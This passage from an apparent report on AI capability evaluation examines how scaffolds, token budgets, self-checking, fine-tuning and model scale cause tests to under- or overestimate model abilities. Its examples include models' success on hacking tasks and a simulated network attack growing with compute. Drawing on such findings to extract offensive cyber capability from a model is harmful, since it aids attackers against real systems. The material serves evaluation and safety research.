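A bad scaffold can apparently hide much of an ability, while an excellent scaffold adds little compared with an adequate one. This would explain why the biggest gaps involve scaffolds that lacked suitable tools or were not made for the task. It also fits METR's 2024 experiment, in which two popular open-source scaffolds did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one.

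A model can get the same score in two scaffolds by solving different tasks. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) examined CORE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can reproduce published research from its code and data. Opus 4.5 solved 82.1% of 39 tasks in each of two scaffolds, but its results differed on 12 of them. It therefore solved six tasks in each scaffold that it failed in the other, and 38 of the 39 in at least one. Some of this difference is probably chance, because two runs in the same scaffold would also differ. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) likewise found that changing the scaffold can alter which tasks a model solves without raising its overall score. An attacker who can try several scaffolds will succeed at a task if any one of them works.

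### Larger token budgets

A tester can also keep the same scaffold and let the model work for longer. The AI Security Institute (AISI) studied this by recording how many tokens a model had used when it first solved each task. Plotting the share of attempts solved within t tokens against t gives a capability curve. If the curve is still rising where the test stops, a larger token budget would probably have given a higher score.

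McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five sets of tasks. They used one simple scaffold, which summarised earlier work when the model's memory filled up. Each model attempted every task ten times and could submit any number of answers per attempt. In half the attempts, it was told whether each answer was right. The researchers counted an attempt as successful if any of its answers was correct, except on HealthBench, where they used the best partial score.

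| Test | Usual budget, in tokens | Larger budget | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (work at a command line) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
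| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, and the gain varied a good deal between models.

For software, AISI's blog post *More compute, more capability* gives a very different impression from the paper. It reports that performance on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro rose by about 25% as budgets grew from 1 million to 10 million tokens. The paper starts from the largest budgets in common use, 7.3 million and 16 million tokens, by which point the models had already made most of those gains. But common budgets also go as low as 0.9 million tokens for TerminalBench and 0.5 million for SWE-Bench Pro. Testers using these smaller budgets would miss a great deal of the improvement, while those using the largest would miss very little. All six models were still improving at 10 million tokens on TerminalBench, but several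 had levelled off before 30 million on SWE-Bench Pro.

Larger token budgets made more difference in hacking. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, based on work with the security company Irregular, found that raising the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens let models solve about another 8% of the institute's tasks. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. An attempt with the largest budget cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. A single attempt is therefore cheap for an attacker, but testing costs more because it requires many attempts at many tasks.

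The effect on time horizons was even larger. According to AISI, the best models with 2.5 million tokens had an 80% success rate on hacking tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, they had the same success rate on tasks that take about 14 hours. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones.

Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed budget cuts them off first. For each task, the institute compared the fewest tokens used in a successful attempt with the time a person would need. It found a power law with an exponent between 0.7 and 1, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about 5 to 10 times as many tokens, though individual tasks vary widely.

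One long task is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The institute's estimates of how long it would take an expert range from 14 to 20 hours. No model finished the attack with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance on such attacks by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. Raising the budget required no particular skill from the person running the model.

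Results from hacking tasks don't necessarily carry over to other work. When METR raised Opus 4.5's token budget in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million, the model's time horizon on METR's mostly software-related tasks barely changed. Testers therefore need to find the token budget at which performance levels off for each ability they measure.

### Why checking matters

More attempts help most when a model can tell which one worked. Suppose each attempt independently has a 5% chance of producing a working attack. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 40% for 10 attempts and 92% for 50. In hacking, the model can run each attack and see whether it gets in. If it couldn't check and had to choose one of its 50 attacks at random, its chance of success would still be 5%.

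A moderately reliable model can also become much more capable at long tasks when it has time to check its work. A model with an 80% chance of completing each step of the ten-step attack finishes the whole attack only 11% of the time. If it notices every failure and can retry each step once, its chance rises to 1 − 0.2² = 96% per step and 66% for the whole attack. This calculation treats the two attempts at a step as independent, but real mistakes are less so, because a model may misunderstand a problem in the same way twice.

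McFadyen and colleagues measured how much models gain from extra attempts at a task. On Humanity's Last Exam, where models had no tools for checking their answers, extra attempts added 25.2 points when the model was told whether each answer was right and 9.3 points when it wasn't. On SWE-Bench Pro, where models could run code themselves, the gains were 16.0 and 12.7 points. Outside feedback mattered less there, probably because the models already got some feedback from running code.

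Epoch AI saw a similar pattern in reasoning models, which improved greatly on mathematics but hardly at all on creative writing or on guessing where a photograph was taken. Answers in mathematics are easy to check, which helps both during training and when a model is solving problems.

AISI attributes the small gain on HealthBench to weak feedback, since a model can't test medical advice as it can test a program. Nearly every attempt ended because the model kept giving much the same answer, leaving most of its 10 million tokens unused. When the researchers split the budget among ten separate attempts and counted the best one, the success rate rose from 50% to 78%, with success defined as beating the median score. The models could often produce a better answer but couldn't reliably recognise it. When the researchers counted only the first or last answer of an attempt, results fell more on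 HealthBench than on any other test.

Advice on laboratory work may resemble HealthBench more than hacking, because a model can't check whether a culture has grown. If so, extra compute alone would add less to a model's usefulness for biological weapons than for computer attacks. The institute has not tested this and considers it an open question where extra compute helps. The user could also supply the missing check, so a trained biologist who can pick the one sound protocol out of ten would get more from the same model than a novice would.

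## Which elicitation methods help only when a model is large enough?

The gain from a prompt, a tool or a round of fine-tuning depends on the model. Between 2021 and 2023, researchers found three methods that did nothing for small models, or made them worse, but helped larger ones a great deal. A tester who tried such a method on a small model and then dropped it would have underestimated the next, larger model.

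### Chain-of-thought prompting

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put eight examples in the prompt before each math problem. The ordinary prompt gave a question and answer for each example, and the chain-of-thought prompt also showed the working. The table gives the percentage of GSM8K word problems that models solved with each prompt. The GPT-3 model sizes are the researchers' best guess.

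| Model | Parameters | Answer only | With steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| LaMDA | 68 billion | 5.7 | 8.2 |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5 | 14.3 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 |

All the models with 8 billion parameters or fewer did worse when they wrote out steps, while all those above 60 billion did better. The threshold also depended on the task. On MAWPS, an easier collection of word problems, writing out steps raised the 8-billion-parameter PaLM's score from 26.2% to 30.5%.

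The small models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning, and often repeated themselves without reaching an answer. Medium-sized models made subtler mistakes. One problem was to find how many 6-inch pieces someone could cut from 4 feet of wire. The 62-billion-parameter PaLM multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24. The 540-billion-parameter version converted 4 feet to 48 inches, divided by 6 and answered 8.

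Two further experiments tested why the steps helped large models. In one, the model wrote a row of dots before answering, which gave it extra computation but no reasoning. In the other, it wrote its reasoning after the answer. Neither method did noticeably better than the ordinary prompt. The large models apparently needed to base their answers on the steps, and doing so helps only if the steps are mostly right.

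### Why a method can hurt before it helps

To see how this produces a threshold, suppose a method takes a model through five steps, and a mistake in any of them makes the answer wrong. The chances multiply, as in exact-match scoring, so a model that gets each step right with probability q gets the answer right with probability q⁵. The model can also skip the steps and answer directly.

| Chance that each step is right | Success with five steps | Success with a direct answer | Effect of the method, in points |
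|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 8% | 15% | −7 |
| 70% | 17% | 20% | −3 |
| 80% | 33% | 25% | +8 |
| 90% | 59% | 30% | +29 |

The method helps when q⁵ is greater than d, the chance that a direct answer is right. If d is 15%, each step has to be right more than about 68% of the time. The model's reliability on each step and its direct answers both improve steadily down the table, while the method goes from harmful to very useful.

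The formula is only a rough guide, but the errors that Wei and colleagues examined fit it fairly well. They read 50 solutions in which the 137-billion-parameter LaMDA reached a wrong answer, and found that 46% were almost correct apart from a small fault, such as a calculation error or one missing step. A slightly more reliable model could have answered many of these problems correctly.

Making some of the steps easier should also lower the threshold. In the invented example, a tool that makes two of the five steps certain raises the weakest model's chance of success from 8% to 0.6³, or 22%, which is better than it does by answering directly. UL2, a Google model with 20 billion parameters, showed a similar effect. On MAWPS, it scored 16.6% with the ordinary prompt, 19.1% when it wrote out steps, and 42.7% when a program did the arithmetic in those steps. A method that adds little on its own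 can therefore add a lot when combined with another.

### Instruction tuning and tools

Instruction tuning means fine-tuning a model on many tasks phrased as instructions, so that it learns to follow instructions for tasks it has not seen. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) tuned a 137-billion-parameter Google model this way on more than 60 sets of language tasks. They tested it on whole types of task that they had left out of the training. With no worked examples in the prompt, the tuned model, FLAN, beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on 20 of 25 test sets.

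The researchers repeated the experiment at five model sizes. Instruction tuning substantially improved performance on unseen tasks at 68 billion and 137 billion parameters, but made it worse at 422 million, 2 billion and 8 billion. They tested no sizes between 8 billion and 68 billion, so the threshold could be anywhere in that range. They suggested that learning about 40 training tasks used up the small models' whole capacity, while the large models had capacity left to learn to follow instructions in general. This explanation is untested, and it differs from the explanation that errors compound over several steps.

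For tools, the threshold was much lower. *Toolformer* (2023) fine-tuned models of five sizes to call a calculator, a question-answering system and a Wikipedia search engine. The tools generally began to help at around 775 million parameters, while the models with 124 million and 355 million parameters did about as well without them. Wikipedia search was an exception and helped smaller models too, perhaps because it was easier to use. On ASDiv, a set of arithmetic word problems, the largest model scored 14.8% with its tools switched off and 40.4% with them on.

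Larger models in this experiment did better without tools, but they also used tools better, so the gap between scores with and without tools stayed wide. The thresholds for the three methods ranged from under 1 billion parameters to tens of billions, so a tester can't rely on any general rule for how large a model must be.

### Newer models gain more from large token budgets

Large token budgets now show a similar pattern, although the comparison is between older and newer models, not small and large ones. In AISI's hacking tests, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens added about 12 hours to the best models' time horizon, but only about 3 hours to that of a less capable recent model, which rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. The proportional gains were similar, though, at about sevenfold for the best models and sixfold for the less capable one.

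A small fixed budget also makes progress look slower. For models released over the past year, AISI's trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. AISI had earlier estimated that the horizon doubled every 4.7 months using the smaller budget. A trend 60% steeper would double it about every 3 months.

The link between a model's release date and its gain from extra tokens varies by subject. McFadyen and colleagues measured how much each tenfold increase in tokens added to a model's score, from the point where it had solved 5% of the tasks until its progress levelled off. They then calculated the rank correlation between this gain and the models' release dates. A correlation of 1 would mean that each newer model gained more than all the older ones, and 0 would mean no relationship. The correlation was 0.94 for hacking, 0.60 for both FrontierMath and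 TerminalBench, 0.20 for SWE-Bench Pro, and close to zero for Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench. Only the hacking result is strong, because it comes from ten models and each of the others comes from six.

Newer models aren't necessarily larger, and Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish the sizes of these models. Better training for long tasks could explain the whole effect.

Splitting a token budget across several short attempts also helps newer models less. McFadyen and colleagues compared ten short attempts with one long attempt on the same total budget, and the advantage of ten attempts shrank with newer models on all five tests in their main experiment. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. A tester who kept using short attempts because they suited an older model would underestimate these three models.

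*Where Should a Stuck Agent Spend Its Next Tokens?* (2026) found the opposite pattern in stuck agents, with extra computation helping stronger models less. Its estimated benefit fell from 0.131 for Qwen3-4B, the weakest model, to 0.101 for the 32-billion-parameter model in the same family. For GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 it was about 0.01, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Extra information remained useful to all of them. The pattern held when the researchers compared situations of similar difficulty, so it was not just because strong models had less left to solve.

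These results may be compatible with AISI's. In a hacking task, a model can use extra tokens to run commands and inspect the target, which gives it new information as well as more time to think. A strong model that lacks a fact it needs may gain little from thinking for longer. If this is right, the gap between small and large token budgets should grow mainly on tasks where a model can gather information as it works.

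### Thresholds that move

Step-by-step reasoning now works in much smaller models than it did in 2022. One reason is distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on short step-by-step solutions written by a 32-billion-parameter model. The smaller model scored 82% on GSM8K, compared with 57% for the 540-billion-parameter PaLM in 2022. Distillation doesn't explain all of this improvement, because the Qwen2.5 models were good at mathematics before this training.

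The amount and kind of training also matter. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) compared two distilled models with 1.5 billion parameters. One learned from a small, carefully chosen set of long solutions and scored 42.6% on the MATH test and 6.7% on AIME, a harder mathematics competition. The other, released by DeepSeek, learned from far more examples and scored 81.8% and 40.0%. But DeepSeek started from a model specialised in mathematics, so the extra examples probably don't account for the whole difference.

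Small models may be less able to acquire this ability on their own. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reported that small models trained by reinforcement learning may not match those distilled from a stronger model. Combining the two methods can work better than distillation alone. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of follow-up work, includes a case where another group trained DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model further with reinforcement learning. Its scores on two mathematics tests rose from 28.9 to 43.1 and from 83.9 to 87.8.

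Li and colleagues found a newer size threshold, for learning from long reasoning. They trained Qwen2.5 models of several sizes on solutions to the same 7,500 mathematics problems. Some copies learned from short solutions, and others from long ones in which the larger model that wrote them reconsidered its work. The table shows average scores on five mathematics tests.

| Parameters | Trained on short solutions | Trained on long solutions |
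|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 19.5 | 14.8 |
| 1.5 billion | 34.2 | 27.0 |
| 3 billion | 43.4 | 40.3 |
| 7 billion | 47.2 | 48.9 |
| 14 billion | 54.3 | 59.2 |
| 32 billion | 59.3 | 73.0 |

This threshold could also change. When the researchers gave the 3-billion-parameter model one long solution for every four short ones, it scored 45.9, higher than with either kind alone. A 1.5-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics also did better with long solutions than a general model of the same size, which suggests that missing knowledge was part of the difficulty.

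Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, compared the small models' scores before and after distillation, which the earlier experiment had not done. In most cases, distillation had made the models worse at mathematics, so much of the table above may show which kind of solution did less damage. The researchers then tried 15 other reasoning tasks on which the larger models were far ahead, leaving the small ones plenty to learn. When they compared short solutions with long ones, distillation consistently helped on 10 of the tasks, but the smallest models learned better from short solutions on only 2 of those 10. The evidence for a general size threshold is therefore weak.

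### What testers should try again

Testers need to retry a method on the next model even if it failed on the last one. In the invented example, a tester of the weakest model would find that five steps gave 8% and a direct answer 15%, and would sensibly report 15%. If the same tester then used only direct answers on the strongest model, they would report 30% for a model that could reach 59%. Counting only these two methods, the elicitation gap would have grown from zero to 29 points even though the tester followed the same procedure both times, so a margin for error based on the weakest model would be far too small.

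The gap can also shrink, as it did for chain of thought once developers trained models to use it. Testers therefore have to measure the gap again for each model, including with combinations of methods that failed separately. They should also keep the scores from before fine-tuning, because fine-tuning meant to draw out an ability can reduce it.

For open-weight models, the minimum size at which an elicitation method helps can fall after release. A test may correctly find that a small model can't use a method, but someone with the weights may later teach the model to use it by training it on the outputs of a stronger model that didn't exist at the time of the test.

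## Can a hidden ability be told apart from a new one?

A small model might fail a test when prompted but pass after fine-tuning, while the next, larger model passes with prompting alone. The small model then had a hidden ability that testers could have drawn out, but anyone comparing only the prompted scores would see an ability emerge with scale. The same ability can therefore count both as one that tests missed and as one that appears with scale.

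### Fine-tuning moves the point of emergence

Snell and colleagues found this pattern with OpenLLaMA, a family of open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. They used checkpoints from throughout each training run to get models with many levels of pretraining loss. Their four main tests were MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and CoLA, where the model judges whether a sentence is grammatical. On all four, prompted scores stayed near chance until the loss fell far enough, as Du and colleagues had found on MMLU and GSM8K.

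The researchers then fine-tuned the checkpoints on each task and tested them again. The scores still stayed flat and then rose, but the rise began at a higher loss, in weaker models. With more fine-tuning examples, it began in even weaker models. Models of different sizes shifted by the same amount if their pretraining loss was the same.

Two equations describe the pattern:

Perf = A · max(E(D) − L, 0) + B

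E(D) = k · log(D)^α + C

Perf is the score, L is the model's pretraining loss and D is the number of fine-tuning examples. E(D) is the point of emergence, the loss at which scores start to rise. While L is above E(D), the difference is negative, so the maximum is zero and the score stays at B, roughly what guessing would give. Once L falls below E(D), the score climbs at a rate set by A. In the second equation, C is the point of emergence when D is 1, and k and α determine how far additional examples move it. The researchers estimated A, B, k, α and C from the test results. To predict what happens with prompting alone, they set D to the number of worked examples in the prompt.

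In an invented case, a four-option test has B = 25% and A = 100 points per unit of loss, with k = 0.05, α = 1, C = 1.9 and natural logarithms. Today's checkpoint has a loss of 2.20, and the next model's will be 1.85.

| Examples | Point of emergence | Today's checkpoint | Next model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, in the prompt | 1.98 | 25% | 38% |
| 300, by fine-tuning | 2.19 | 25% | 59% |
| 5,000, by fine-tuning | 2.33 | 38% | 73% |

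Testers find no sign of the ability when they prompt today's checkpoint or fine-tune it on 300 examples. When they fine-tune it on 5,000 examples, it scores 38%, and the next model will reach the same score with prompting alone. Under the sorting rule from the start of the report, either the better method or the new model would have been enough to get that score.

The equations can also be used to predict emergence in advance. Snell and colleagues fitted them using only the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints, which were all at or close to chance when prompted, and checked the predictions against the two larger models. On all four tests, the predicted point of emergence was within 0.1 units of loss of the true one. They then left out the strongest of the small checkpoints to see how early they could predict emergence. Predictions succeeded using models trained on about a quarter of the compute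 needed for emergence on MMLU and GSM8K, but needed models with nearly half of it on CoLA and just over half on CommonsenseQA. OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's performance from models trained on a thousandth of the compute, but for tasks on which smaller models were already improving.

They also tried APPS, a hard programming test on which even the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 solved only 0.16% of problems. The equations predicted emergence at around 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, but no LLaMA 2 model of that size existed to test the prediction.

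None of this shows whether the weaker models already had the ability. Snell and colleagues leave open whether fine-tuning uncovers an ability the model already has or speeds up a change that more pretraining would have brought. The fine-tuning examples can't have supplied the whole ability, because the weakest checkpoints stayed near chance after training on them. But the stronger checkpoints may have started with only the prerequisites, such as basic arithmetic and an understanding of the questions.

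### Is emergence just better learning from examples?

A large model can often learn a task from a few examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights, which is called in-context learning. In 2023 Lu and colleagues proposed that this explains many of the abilities others had called emergent. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) summarises their argument that larger models get predictably better at learning from examples, and that instruction tuning makes them better at following requests. If so, a model that suddenly passes dozens of tests may have gained one general skill rather than dozens of separate abilities.

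In *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025) produced 90 instruction-tuned models from LLaMA-2 and Mistral base models with 7 or 13 billion parameters. Without examples in the prompt, the base models did little better than guessing. With examples, they tended to do well on the same tasks that their instruction-tuned versions did well on when given only the question. The researchers concluded that pretraining data limits what both kinds of model can do, and that instruction tuning doesn't remove the limit, though the choice of tuning tasks has some influence.

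A correlation can't fully support that conclusion. Two models that share most of their training would probably do poorly on the same tasks even if tuning had added a new ability to one of them. The experiment also provides little evidence about much larger models with heavier post-training.

A more basic objection is that in-context learning also depends on scale. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) describes an experiment in which the labels on the prompt's examples were swapped to contradict their usual meanings. Small models kept to the usual meanings, while larger ones could follow the new rule given enough examples. Attributing many emergent abilities to in-context learning therefore still leaves the growth of that one ability unexplained.

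Another experiment in their survey gives the explanation some support. Elhady and colleagues continued training the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on Basque text. One copy saw only Basque, and another saw a mixture that was 20% English. Both became almost equally good at predicting Basque. Between training steps 2,000 and 4,000, the copy with some English gained eight points on multiple-choice tests, but the Basque-only copy never made a similar gain. By step 2,000, the Basque-only copy had almost completely lost the ability to learn from examples in the prompt. This result is also a reason for caution about the emergence equations, which assume that models with the same loss have the same abilities.

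Krakauer and colleagues think researchers should look for emergence inside the network rather than in test scores. They would reserve the word for cases where a network reorganises internally in a way that allows a simpler description of its behaviour. One of a few candidates comes from Berti and colleagues, who report that models from three recent families contain components that turn words into abstract variables, much like the letters in algebra, and use them to work out rules. Four versions of GPT-2, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, lacked robust components of this kind and did poorly at the same task. A missing component is better evidence that an ability is absent than a low score is. But GPT-2 is also older and was trained on different data, so size may not explain the difference.

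### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers greatly improves models at mathematics and programming. If this training only draws out abilities the base model already has, testers could find much of the improvement in advance by examining the base model thoroughly, but they have to test the trained model if the training creates new abilities.

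Researchers have mostly argued about this using a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its expected pass@k for that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A high pass@1 means the model is reliable, while a high pass@256 means it can reach a correct answer within 256 tries.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on tests of mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter model given 128 attempts scored about 9 points higher before the training than after it.

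A hypothetical test with two problems shows how this can happen. The base model solves one problem in 10% of attempts and the other in 2%. Training raises the success rate on the easier problem to 90%, but the model now rarely tries the approach that works on the harder one, so its success rate there drops to 0.1%.

| Model | Easier problem | Harder problem | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
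| Base | 10% | 2% | 6% | Almost 100% |
| Trained | 90% | 0.1% | 45% | 61% |

With so many attempts, a model might reach the right answer through bad reasoning. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's work on the 25 hardest GSM8K questions it had answered correctly, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. For only two problems, they also measured how likely the base model was to produce the trained model's solutions, and found that these resembled solutions the base model was already likely to write. A distilled model, by contrast, beat its base model at every number of attempts, so it had apparently acquired something new.

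They concluded that current reinforcement learning makes a model find correct solutions more often but doesn't give it new ones. *What Broke & Why* (2026) later reported the same crossover in Qwen3-14B, in an experiment that cost about three dollars. Reinforcement learning raised pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. On a test of 30 problems, that drop would be a single problem.

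Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that pass@256 falls but dispute what it means. During training, a model typically makes eight attempts at each problem. If one succeeds, the estimated success rate is 1/8, which puts pass@256 at 1 − (7/8)^256, or almost exactly 1. More training on that problem can't raise pass@256, but it keeps narrowing the range of solutions the model tries. Most training goes to problems like this, so losses elsewhere can hide real gains.

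Researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same set of problems 20 times. Between the fifth and the twentieth pass, average pass@1 on two hard tests barely changed, from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The trained model solved some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it failed a larger number that the base model had solved. When the researchers trained the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests.

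This is good evidence against drawing strong conclusions from the overall decline. It's weaker evidence that reinforcement learning creates new abilities, because a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row. The base model may have been able to solve some of the "new" problems, but only very rarely.

Other researchers argue that training combines simple skills into solutions the base model never had. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defends this view, citing experiments with artificial tasks in which pass@k rose substantially. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites evidence that models learn to combine skills they learned in pretraining, but says it's unclear how far they can learn completely new ones.

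When a task combines several steps, the same improvement in each step can look like sharpening or like a new ability, depending on how long the task is. If a base model gets each step right 30% of the time and training raises this to 80%, success on a two-step task goes from 9% to 64%, which looks like better reliability. On a ten-step task, it goes from 0.0006% to 11%. The base model would need about 170,000 attempts on average to succeed once at the ten-step task, so a tester who made 256 would almost certainly conclude that it lacked the ability.

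The conclusion therefore depends partly on k, the number of attempts allowed. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random text would eventually contain the right answer given enough attempts, so they kept k within a practical range. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review, calls the dispute unresolved and suggests that the result depends on the task. Training mainly makes the model more reliable where the base model already succeeds, and may produce new behaviour near the edge of what the base model can do. This view fits the evidence better than either extreme. The experiments that found only sharpening used fairly small open models, and Yue and colleagues suggest that longer training, or practice over many turns in an interactive environment, might do more than sharpen.

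### How much fine-tuning counts as teaching?

With enough examples, fine-tuning can teach a model things it didn't know. Some researchers, though, hold that models learn nearly everything in pretraining and that post-training mostly adjusts style and format. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, found this view an oversimplification at best. In their experiments, scores kept rising as a power law with the number of fine-tuning examples, and suitable post-training made models much better at using new knowledge.

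Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, proposed a way to measure how much a model takes in. A model's loss on an answer can be expressed in bits, with fewer bits for answers it predicts well. The measure, excess description length (EDL), is

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n · L_test

where ℓᵢ is the loss on the i-th training answer just before the model learns from it, n is the number of examples, and L_test is the finished model's average loss on new examples. The sum grows for as long as the model is still making errors that it will later stop making.

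EDL can distinguish two models that have the same scores before and after training. Suppose both start by guessing among four options, which takes 2 bits per answer, and both reach 0.5 bits per answer after training on 10,000 examples. One drops to 0.5 bits after five examples, so its EDL is 5 × (2 − 0.5) = 7.5 bits. The other keeps guessing for 5,000 examples before it improves, so its EDL is 7,500 bits. Training seems to have brought out an ability the first model already had, but taught the second model a new one.

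*Bits That Count* reports that eliciting an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a similar level, and that a single example is sometimes enough to bring out much of a model's best performance. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, adjusting 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning.

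Donoway and colleagues also report that each additional example adds less information than the last during elicitation, whereas the amount per example can rise at first during teaching, because the model needs several pieces before any of them is much use. Teaching a model a related skill beforehand, such as multiplication written with symbols, reduced the information it needed for the target task by a factor of 10 to 100 and turned a case of teaching into one of elicitation. A model can therefore be missing only one piece of an ability. The method so far covers only supervised fine-tuning, so it can't yet settle the dispute over reinforcement learning.

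Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, treat the difference between a hidden ability and a new one as a matter of degree. They look for the shortest program, including any data or extra weights it contains, that gets a given model to a given score. For some tasks, 151 kilobytes was enough for strong performance. Pretrained models could already reach strong scores, but getting their best scores typically took megabytes or gigabytes. After post-training, far shorter programs were enough.

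Vergara-Browne and colleagues don't set a program length above which adapting a model counts as teaching it a new ability, because they see no principled way to choose one. They also prove that nobody can compute the length of the shortest possible program. A search for that program, like a test score, can therefore show that an ability is easy to bring out, but not that it is hard to bring out.

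### When the distinction is sharp

Some cases are still clear. If the same weights succeed when given a larger token budget or a general instruction to check their work, the ability was hidden, since neither could have taught the model how to do the task. A model lacks the ability to recite a private network's password if nobody has ever given it the password or a way to obtain it. An ability is also new for practical purposes if the old model still scores no better than chance after extensive fine-tuning on good examples, while the new one succeeds with just a prompt.

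Most results from fine-tuning and reinforcement learning fall between these cases, and for them it's more useful to report what it took to bring out the ability. If ten examples from a textbook are enough, almost anyone who can fine-tune the model already has access to the ability. If it takes 10,000 unpublished laboratory records, only the few people who hold those records could add it, and they may need the model less. Testers could check how much the examples contribute by training a much weaker model on the same ones. If the weaker model learns the task equally well, most of the ability probably came from the examples.

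How much fine-tuning an ability needs also affects which model needs safeguards. The invented checkpoint scored 25% when prompted and 38% after fine-tuning on 5,000 examples. If its developer publishes the weights, anyone with similar examples can reach 38%, so the safeguards have to be in place before release. If the developer keeps the weights and doesn't let customers fine-tune them, the immediate risk is smaller, though a better prompt or scaffold might still bring out some of the ability. In that case, the developer should expect the next model to show the ability without any fine-tuning, and prepare safeguards for that model before its training finishes.

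## When does a jump between model generations escape testing?

A failed forecast doesn't have to end in a capability surprise, because developers can test the finished model before they release it. The argument has three premises:

1. Once a model exists, testers can measure its abilities directly instead of predicting them from smaller models.
2. A sound test with good elicitation shows an ability whether or not any earlier model had it.
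3. If the results arrive before the model can do harm, the developer can still delay it or add safeguards.

A sudden jump can therefore surprise forecasters without surprising testers. It surprises testers only if they have no test for the ability, use a test that is too easy, test a different version of the model, or test too late. Poor elicitation can also hide an ability, whether the ability developed suddenly or gradually.

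### Abilities that nobody tests for

Testers may leave an ability out of their threat model because nobody thought of it or it seemed implausible. Barnett and Thiergart expect such omissions to become more common as models grow more powerful, partly because models learn from far more varied material than any person does.

Testers can also test each skill an attack requires without testing the whole attack. Barnett and Thiergart describe a model that narrowly fails every one of these skill tests and so appears safe, although it might be able to learn the missing skills from material in its prompt. For example, testers might find that a model can't operate a certain industrial controller and conclude that it can't sabotage a factory. The model might be able to operate the controller if an attacker pastes the manual into the prompt.

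Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, on 7 April 2026. Two months later, outsiders had no good way to measure how much better it was than earlier models at finding flaws in software. A hacker has to find a flaw before writing an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) drew on about fifteen sets of hacking tests, but most of them measured how well models write exploits. Epoch AI knew of no test for finding flaws in source code that was still hard enough for the best models, except perhaps a private one at Anthropic that also involved writing exploits.

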